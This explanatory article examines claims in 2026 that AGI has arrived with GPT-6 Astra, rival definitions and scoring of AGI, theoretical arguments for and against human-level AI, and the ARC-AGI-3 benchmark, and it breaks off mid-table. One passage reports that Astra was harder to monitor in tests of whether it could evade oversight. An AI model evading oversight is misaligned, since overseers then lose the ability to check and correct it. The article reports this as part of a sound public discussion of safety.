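# Will AI match or exceed human abilities, and why do developers keep building more powerful systems?

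## The claims, and what "human-level" means

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, such as reading, reasoning, planning, remembering and learning new skills. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has long said that AGI is its goal. For most of that time, people argued about whether and when such a system would arrive. In September 2026, two of the best-known people in the industry said that it already had.

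On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). But he also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Brockman replied that the era was beginning, whether one dated it from this model, the last or the next. *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (ASCII.jp, 2026) includes both posts.

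Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out within the week. OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim AGI either, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise. Days before the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly dismissed AGI as "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

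Huang had said the same thing in March, in answer to a specific definition. The podcast host Lex Fridman proposed an AI that could launch and run a company worth more than a billion dollars. Gulf News' *Nvidia CEO says AI can now make real money* reports that Huang agreed this was already possible, because Fridman had not said the company must last. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Huang also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, and that Brockman, judging the same generation of systems that spring, thought OpenAI was only "70 to 80% there".

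The launch of Astra also raised the question of why developers keep building systems that they say could be dangerous. Under its own safety rules, OpenAI had rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company had slowed the release to add safety tests. Fried reported that OpenAI also admitted Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and that it called the decline serious. Many people who build such systems go further and say that more powerful ones could be catastrophic, yet they continue to build them. Why they do so is a separate question from whether AGI is coming, and a person can be confident about one and quite unsure about the other.

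### Models, agents and tests

The system OpenAI released is a model, meaning a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question or a picture of a screen, into an output. Computers set these numbers during training, rather than people writing them by hand. They adjust the numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well, then adjust them further by rewarding good answers and finished tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but would not be one now.

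Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a model. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most of this computation, at a site in Texas. It was OpenAI's largest training run to that point. Nvidia supplied the chips, and Huang wrote in his post about AGI that another 400,000 would come online next. His company gains when people believe that more chips lead to general intelligence. That is a reason to ask how he defines AGI, though it doesn't make him wrong.

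A chatbot answers a question and stops, while an agent uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps without instructions at each one. In OpenAI's demonstration, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. The same model can work as a chatbot or as an agent. Much of the difference comes from the harness, the software around the model that determines what information the model receives and retains, and what actions it can take.

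A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used like an exam to compare systems with each other or with people. A high score is good evidence of ability on those tasks and weaker evidence of ability on others. It is hardly evidence at all if the model's training data included the answers. Researchers call this problem contamination and usually guard against it by keeping the test questions private.

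### Three claims that people run together

"AI will be able to do anything a human can" may mean that AI can do every cognitive task, that AI can do every job, or that AI will do whatever people want. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

The claim about cognitive tasks is the narrowest, because a system could satisfy it without a body and regardless of cost.

An AI could match human cognitive abilities and still not replace workers. Some jobs include physical tasks, such as lifting patients in nursing, and employers will not replace a worker with a machine that costs more. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AGI in their sense does not directly predict automation. A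 narrow technology can also be very profitable, so profit does not establish that a system is AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can earn $100 billion in profit, and Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

To do whatever people want, an AI system needs alignment as well as ability. An aligned system pursues what its developers and users intend. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes what a system can do from what it will tend to do, and leaves the second out of its measure of AGI. An AI system also needs to be reliable. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and never catches its own mistakes will finish a ten-step task without error only about 60% of the time. And many things people want depend on more than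 the AI system. It might design an excellent bridge, but somebody must still supply the steel, and the riverbank's owners must agree to sell.

Brockman's remarks show how easy it is to shift from one claim to another. In the spring he predicted an AI able to do almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer, which is the claim about cognitive tasks, limited to computer work. In the Stratechery interview he described the founders' old vision as an AI that could do anything people want help with. An excellent exam result would support the first statement, but the second would also require evidence of how the system behaves when nobody is checking and whether people would let it act.

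### The main definitions and what they leave out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has dozens of definitions, and the early ones were about breadth. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper to describe systems that could be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, according to Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg. The word "general" distinguished these systems from programs that did one thing, such as playing chess.

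Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that breadth and level are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could be asked about anything. Because of this breadth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI arrived years ago, when models acquired language. Goertzel, who has used Astra, disagrees about what it amounts to, saying that it only does faster what Goertzel could do alone and that it lacks a creative spark. More facts about Astra would not settle this disagreement, because Agüera y Arcas is talking about range and Goertzel is talking about originality.

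**OpenAI's charter** defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." (quoted in Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). A system must outperform humans across many kinds of work and do that work without a person directing each action. The definition is attractive because it concerns something people care about. But "most" could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, which would give different answers. It is also unclear whether manual work counts, and raising one's own children is excluded because it is unpaid. No laboratory test can show that a system meets the definition, because the evidence has to come from workplaces.

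Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) replaced the single threshold with a series of levels, grading systems separately on depth and breadth of performance. Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that DeepMind put the frontier language models of the time at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and judged that no public system had yet reached "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI. Grading systems by level makes for a less heated argument than a yes-or-no question, but the framework lacked an agreed set of tests for deciding a system's level.

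DeepMind's 2026 framework is meant to supply those tests. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. Evaluators would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show what share of these adults the system beats in each faculty.

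They expect a system above the median on all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. This standard is harder to meet than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. They are related, so the true share is higher, but still far below half. A system that met the standard would have more even abilities than most of the people it was compared with.

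The framework doesn't cover speed, alignment or performance in deployment, which Burnell and colleagues say also need measuring. It sets out a careful procedure but came without results for any system. The researchers found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and were still building private tests to fill them.

**Hendrycks and colleagues** published scores for AI systems. They define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as that of "a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by giving people many different tests and working out which results rise and fall together. Each of the ten broad abilities counts for 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

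| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

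The total score doubled in about two years, but scores still varied widely between abilities, which people in the field call jaggedness. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a category that includes everyday tasks such as recalling what the user talked about yesterday. Both models are old by September 2026 standards. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only these two, so it has no score for any model close to Astra.

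The test also leaves out bodily skill and specialised professional knowledge, and its examples are in English. People grade the tasks by hand, so two graders may reach different totals. A score of 100 requires mastery of every tested ability, so many well-educated adults would fall short of AGI.

Some researchers reject this kind of scoring. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system picks up new skills, so knowledge alone doesn't count. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that "AGI" originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that definitions based on benchmarks or economic value have weakened that meaning. They have a point about the history, but their standard is hard to apply because any situation that a tester writes down and scores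 becomes a benchmark.

### How the averaging rule decides the verdict

Even people who accept the same ten abilities and the same scores can disagree about the total. Take a system that scores 90 out of 100 on eight abilities and 10 on the other two. There are three ordinary ways to average the scores:

- Arithmetic mean: (8 × 90 + 2 × 10) / 10 = 74.
- Geometric mean: the tenth root of 90⁸ × 10², which is about 58.
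- Harmonic mean: 10 / (8/90 + 2/10), which is about 35.

With the bar set at 50, the same system passes under two of these rules and fails under the third.

A car journey shows how the choice of average matters. If a car spends eight hours at 90 km/h and two at 10, its average speed is 74 km/h, the arithmetic mean. If it instead covers ten stretches of equal length, eight at 90 and two at 10, its average is about 35, the harmonic mean, because it spends most of its time on the slow stretches. The arithmetic mean suits an AI system whose tasks each need a single ability. The harmonic mean suits one whose tasks each need all ten, because the weak abilities then limit performance on every task. Real work is often like the second case. For example, an assistant who reasons superbly but forgets each meeting by the next morning will have trouble running a project.

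*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) builds a measure on this idea. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which lets a strength make up for a weakness, and Fourati thinks general intelligence should not work that way. All three averages come from one formula, which raises each score to a power p, takes the ordinary average, and then undoes the power. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p = 1, the harmonic mean when p = −1, and the geometric mean as p approaches 0. A lower p penalizes weak abilities more heavily. Fourati averages the result over the whole range from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one value of p.

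By this measure GPT-5 drops from 58 to 24 and GPT-4 from 27 to 7. (Fourati's starting score for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total in the table.) As support, Fourati notes that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, which is closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak support, because percentages on different scales aren't directly comparable.

A more serious difficulty is that GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, and a single zero makes a geometric or harmonic mean zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Replacing them with 1 out of 100 would have given about 39, so the stricter figures depend heavily on a technical constant and on one ability. Fourati also considers an imaginary successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30 for memory storage. Its arithmetic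 mean is three points higher than GPT-5's, while its geometric mean is about 55 instead of 16.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired because it has no long-term memory. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total, which is better practice because the total doesn't show where a system would fail, whichever mean is used to calculate it.

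### Does a notebook count as memory?

Whether AI counts as human-level depends heavily on memory, so it matters what counts as memory. The numbers inside a model normally stay fixed once training ends, so it does not learn from a conversation as a person would. Developers work around this by giving the model a very long record to read, or by letting it write notes to itself. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that these are an inefficient way to mask the weakness and will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

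Brockman takes the opposite view. He told Stratechery that what matters is whether the system learns from people and adapts to their needs, and that whether its memory sits inside the model or in a scratchpad is a detail. He added that scratchpads had worked far better than anyone at OpenAI would have guessed two years earlier. Burnell and colleagues are closer to Brockman's view. They judge a system by what it accomplishes, including with its built-in tools, but concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator.

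Part of this dispute can be tested. *A Definition of AGI* includes the task of formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. A system with good notes may well manage that, and if it also handled the rest of the category, its score there would no longer be zero and the stricter averages would rise sharply. That would not show whether notes still suffice after a year in a job, when there are thousands of pages and nobody has said which ones matter.

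### Who sets the threshold, and what does not depend on it

Aguilera Briones tested a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Definitions based on level of capability, psychological profile or efficiency of learning did not, and the economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may be out of date or open to dispute. It is harder to dismiss the overall pattern, that the verdict depends on the definition. "Better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions, and choosing these largely decides the outcome. Aguilera Briones adds that the choice can move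 company valuations and trigger or delay regulation, which gives the firms involved a stake in it.

Other thresholds also matter. Hendrycks and colleagues follow Nick Bostrom in defining superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. They use "Recursive AI" for a system that could carry out all of AI research and produce markedly better successors without human input, which might lead to superintelligence. They also list systems that could engineer a pandemic pathogen or run a cyber campaign against a power grid, and note that some of these could arrive before AGI. A model doesn't need long-term memory, musical ability or an economic role to break into a well-defended network. OpenAI's "critical" rating for Astra is based only on this kind of ability, so it would stand even if Brockman's and Huang's claims were premature.

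## Arguments from theory: can a machine match people at everything?

The standard argument that human-level AI is possible does not rely on any existing system. It starts with the brain:

1. The human brain is a physical system, and it produces general intelligence.
2. A computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical system to any precision.
3. Therefore some computer could produce general intelligence.

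The premise about simulation is called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed that a very simple idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, can calculate anything that a person could calculate by following fixed rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended the idea to physical systems, proposing that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite one. Many people who think the mind is physical accept this, but it is an unproven conjecture about physics.

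The argument uses a particle-by-particle simulation of a brain only to show that at least one suitable machine could exist. Engineers wouldn't need to build that simulation, and a more efficient design might have little in common with a brain.

### Which premise the critics reject

Someone who believes in an immaterial mind can deny that the brain alone produces intelligence. The best-known critics accept that it does but object to other parts of the argument.

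The physicist Roger Penrose denies that a computer can simulate everything the brain does. The philosopher John Lucas published an earlier version of the argument in 1961, and Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) sets out Penrose's version. Suppose a program M captures all of a person's mathematical ability. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if M never proves anything false, there is a true statement about numbers, G, that M cannot prove. But a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true, so M does not capture all of the person's ability. Penrose concludes that the brain uses some physical process that no Turing machine can reproduce. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out that Penrose still allows thinking to be some other kind of computation.

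The weak point is the condition that M never proves anything false. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if M is free of error, and M can prove the same conditional statement. To conclude that G is true, the person would have to know that M is free of error, which nobody could check for a program as complicated as a mathematician's brain. Real mathematicians also make mistakes, so a program that accurately reproduced a mathematician's reasoning would not meet the condition.

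In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to AI researchers' assumption that, because the brain obeys physical laws, thinking follows rules a programmer can write down. Planets obey the law of gravity without solving equations, and a skilled driver changes gear without consulting a manual. Dreyfus held that people know what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and a shared culture, and that no list of facts could replace this background. His objection was strong against the hand-written programs of the 1970s, but it is weaker against models that learn from examples, because they have picked up a good deal of everyday common sense from text.

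Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who have written a book arguing that AGI is mathematically impossible, answer the argument from the brain in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They are materialists and accept that a computer could simulate a brain given the right equations and starting conditions, but they say that nobody can get these. A simulation would need the initial quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which the brain keeps exchanging energy and information.

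Landgrebe and Smith extend the objection to machine learning. A model that learns from past data is guaranteed to do well only if new situations come from the same source as the old ones. They hold that human life never meets this condition because it is non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They contrast this with a bet that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal chances. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player, who wins half the rounds, loses about 5% a round. If every player starts with $100, a typical player has about 50 cents after 100 rounds, while the average is above $13,000.

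The bet shows how an average can mislead, but it is easy to model, and Landgrebe and Smith say that real complex systems are different. The step from there to impossibility is doubtful. A model loses its guarantee of success when new data differ from the training data, but it may still succeed. Landgrebe and Smith also say that human brains respond sensibly to non-ergodic situations without preparation. If a brain can do this without a complete mathematical model of the world, it is unclear why a machine would need one. They answer that computers run only algorithms, and that every algorithm implements a mathematical model. In that sense, a machine that responded sensibly would itself be the model, and whether training can produce such a machine is an empirical question.

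### A theorem about learning human behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more precise objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a program with human-like behaviour could exist. But they argue that nobody can find it by learning from data, because the search would take far too long.

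They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw examples of how people behave in different situations, with no errors in the data, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The formal version has three parts:

- Each situation *s* is a string of *n* zeros and ones, and each behaviour is a string of some fixed length.
- In each situation, a certain set of behaviours, B_s, out of all possible behaviours, B, counts as human-like.
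- Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than a limit K, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

This is a very low bar. If one of four possible behaviours is human-like, chance is 25%. The program has to beat chance by a margin, ε(n), that doesn't shrink too fast as situations get longer. A margin of 1/n² is enough, which is one in a million for situations of 1,000 bits. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, only with a probability that meets the same condition.

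Van Rooij and colleagues prove that the task is still intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. Their proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must say which is true. Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that this puzzle is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

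The proof then runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast learning method for Ingenia's task exists.
2. Give it the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh strings. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

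This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, with only a small chance of error. So if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, Ingenia's task has none either.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and can only be a "decoy". They say that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole. Van Rooij repeated the claim in 2026 in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, saying that companies won't even get close, however many resources they use.

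### The assumption behind the theorem

The theorem assumes that no fast algorithm can solve every NP problem, even if the algorithm may make random choices and occasionally err. Computer scientists widely believe this assumption, which Guerzhoy writes as NP ⊄ BPP, but have not proved it.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a related belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. It says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the size of the formula. One of OpenAI's models found a faster algorithm, which the company released on 26 October. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that a version of the proof in Lean, a language in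 which a computer checks every step, gives a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

The refutation doesn't invalidate the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains that the new algorithm is subexponential but not polynomial, so it doesn't settle whether NP problems can be solved quickly. Hirahara's hardness result doesn't assume the hypothesis either.

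It does weaken van Rooij and colleagues' claim that larger situations will necessarily consume an "astronomical" amount of resources. NP-hardness alone does not give a rate of growth, and researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis to get one. Still, even subexponential growth can be too fast for large problems to be solved in practice. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would need about 10³⁰ steps for an input of size 10,000, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second some 40,000 years.

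### Is the theorem about people?

Guerzhoy (2024) makes a more damaging objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the data in Ingenia's task as pairs of situations and human behaviours, but their proof allows the data to follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. The learning method therefore has to cope with patterns that no person would produce, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to hide any regularity.

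Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to other tasks. The proof uses no facts about people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, and "prove" that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, which machines were already doing by 2012. The same proof would even "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

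Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language. Every learning method has an inductive bias, meaning that it finds some patterns more easily than others, and it can work well on data that suit this bias while failing on arbitrary data. Similarly, SAT problems are hard as a class, but those with only two parts per clause are easy.

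Hirahara's paper gives another reason for caution. In the hard cases it constructs, a program that fits the data is easy to find with a standard method for solving linear equations, but it is hard to decide whether such a program can be made short enough. The difficulty therefore depends heavily on the size limit K, and van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer can raise K by buying more memory.

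A defender could answer that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so some human behaviour must be as hard to learn as anything else. Guerzhoy replies that it is far from obvious that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they use paper and the training data include their written steps, the learning may become much easier.

This reply refutes the proof, but as Guerzhoy explicitly says, it doesn't show that a machine can learn human behaviour. A proof either way would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

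In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If no physical process can do this tractably, either NP problems are easy or something exponentially unlikely happened. The argument makes a blanket claim of intractability hard to believe, but it gives little idea of the resources a developer would need, since evolution had billions of years and didn't work from records of human behaviour.

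### Is any intelligence general?

Some researchers object that the term "general intelligence" describes nothing in people or machines. They often appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. Under this theorem, no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems. For example, suppose three objects each have a hidden label, yes or no, and all eight ways of labelling them are equally likely. Seeing two labels gives no information about the third, so every rule for guessing it is right half the time.

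But almost all of those possible problems are noise. Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and Wilson argued in 2024 that real data are far more regular, and that neural networks are biased towards regular patterns. They found that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields. A learner can therefore be general across real-world problems without being general across every mathematically possible one.

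Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, said in December 2025 that general intelligence does not exist and that people are highly specialised. In his view, people seem general to themselves because they cannot imagine the problems they are unable to think about. He gave vision as an example. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort the resulting patterns into two groups, and the brain's connections could encode only a tiny fraction of them.

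Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that a brain is roughly a Turing machine and could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people invented chess and built airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

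Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of a word, as LeCun also said. AGI is defined by comparison with people, so if people are specialised, a machine has less to match. LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, though not with the methods most companies use now.

François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning over a stated range of tasks, allowing for what the system knew at the start and how much practice it had. Stating the range takes specialisation into account. People are specialised too. For example, they are good at sketching a short route through scattered points but bad at finding the longest one.

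By this definition, a machine could equal people on every task and still be less intelligent if it needed far more practice to do so. A child hears something like 100 million words by the early teens, while Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion words and word fragments. Whether that matters depends on the use. An employer may not care how much text a model was trained on, but will care if it needs thousands of examples to learn the firm's own procedures.

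### More computation or a different design?

Even if human-level AI is possible, developers need a way to build it. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, addressed this in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers had tried to build their own knowledge of the subject into their systems. Each time, general methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually worked better. Sutton expected this to continue.

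A year later, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI quantified the idea by measuring a language model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss fell as roughly C^(−0.05), where C is compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about 11%. The scaling hypothesis is the further claim that lower loss will keep bringing broader abilities, perhaps up to human level. The formula itself doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when.

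LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expected the opposite. In 2022, LeCun argued that intelligence needs a world model, an internal picture of how things work that lets a system predict the results of its actions. He also argued that predicting text would not produce one. Marcus argued the same year that larger models would still make things up and reason unreliably, and that developers should combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

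Guerzhoy classifies LeCun's objection as a claim about learning. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range, which suggests that it could hold a world model. But as Landgrebe and Smith point out, this proof does not show that training on a finite amount of data will produce the right network.

The critics' most specific predictions have held up poorly. In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that even a vastly larger text model would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because no text explains it. By the following year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. LeCun also argued that errors accumulate, so a long answer is almost certain to go wrong. That argument assumes that a model never corrects its mistakes, but current models often do.

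Landgrebe and Smith predicted on 9 October 2026 that machines would fail on material absent from their training data. Seventeen days later, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The refutation could not have been in the training data because nobody had known it. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that mathematics is a closed world with fixed rules and that their argument concerns open-ended situations, but their prediction as worded made no exception for mathematics.

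Marcus's prediction about reliability has held up better. In Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), David Krueger, head of the organisation Evitable, still called made-up information a major limitation. The use of Lean also looks rather like the combination of networks and symbols that Marcus wanted. For 3-SAT, though, Lean served more to verify the proof than to find it. OpenAI says that its model found the proof on 16 October and checked it in Lean the next day, Enter.co reports.

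The critics also described two remaining gaps, one of which is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience without forgetting. Developers now use notes and long records as a substitute. The philosopher Raphaël Millière told Scienceline that some people are betting on continual learning as the missing piece.

The other gap is in learning from few examples. Millière described asking an image model for a bicycle riding a pelican and repeatedly getting a pelican riding a bicycle. A seven-year-old girl drew the right picture at once. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed model, and newer models may well draw the picture. It is much better established that models need more data than people do.

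The supporters of scaling were right that more computation would keep improving AI systems, but their narrower claim that larger text predictors would be enough is harder to assess. Frontier models now also learn from images, from rewards for finished tasks and from long attempts at hard problems. These methods use more computation, as Sutton recommended, but they also mean that nobody has tested how far text alone would have gone. Sutton doesn't regard language models as a clean example of the bitter lesson. He said in a 2025 interview that they depend too much on human writing and cannot learn on the job. No one has trained a system of LeCun's preferred design with the same resources either, so the success of language models doesn't show that they are the best route.

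### What possibility leaves open

Theory can address whether a human-level machine is possible, and the argument from the brain is a good reason to think it is. Penrose's objection depends on physics that nobody has found, and the other objections are about whether people could build or train such a machine.

Theory is much less useful for predicting when such a system might arrive, what resources it would take, or which method would work. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and on these questions they are right. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that general intelligence can run on little power once it exists. It doesn't show how many chips or years it would take to build the first artificial version, or whether language models are the way to do it. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone builds a system with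 human-level language, it will be working before anyone proves it possible.

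## Tests that set AI against people

Researchers compare AI with people by giving both the same tasks, and the result depends heavily on the conditions. Careful testers keep most of their tasks private so that models don't see them in training, but even that can fail. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs François Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on puzzles in which numbers stand for colours. The model used the right colours although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. The foundation concluded in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model had probably seen a good deal of ARC-AGI data in training.

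Testers also have to choose whether to compare AI with ordinary adults or specialists, give the people and the AI similar time and tools, and decide how many tries to allow. A system that solves a problem once in four tries has shown that it can solve it, but an employer would also want to know how often it fails.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of short video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely on ideas that people grasp early in life, for example that objects persist and bump into each other. The games are turn-based, so fast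 reflexes don't help.

The foundation made 25 of the games public and kept 110 private, and it designed the private ones to be harder and different in kind. It tested candidate games on 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game for the first time. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten finished every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that each game has some ordinary people who can solve it. A typical person might not solve them all.

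The score measures how efficiently a player learns. For each level that an AI system finishes, the testers compare its number of actions, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

Level score = (h / a)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished that level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, the system scores 25%. An unfinished level scores zero, and the testers stop a system that takes five times as many actions as the baseline. Beating the baseline earns a small, capped bonus.

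Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level carries 1/15 of the weight and the last carries 5/15. A system that takes twice the human number of actions to finish each of the first three levels and then gets stuck would score 25% × (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 10%. A system can therefore make a fair amount of progress and still score low.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, no frontier model scored as high as 1%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for that model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the foundation's December results, which show similar gaps for newer models.

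| Model | When | Standard harness | Developer's own features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.2% | – |
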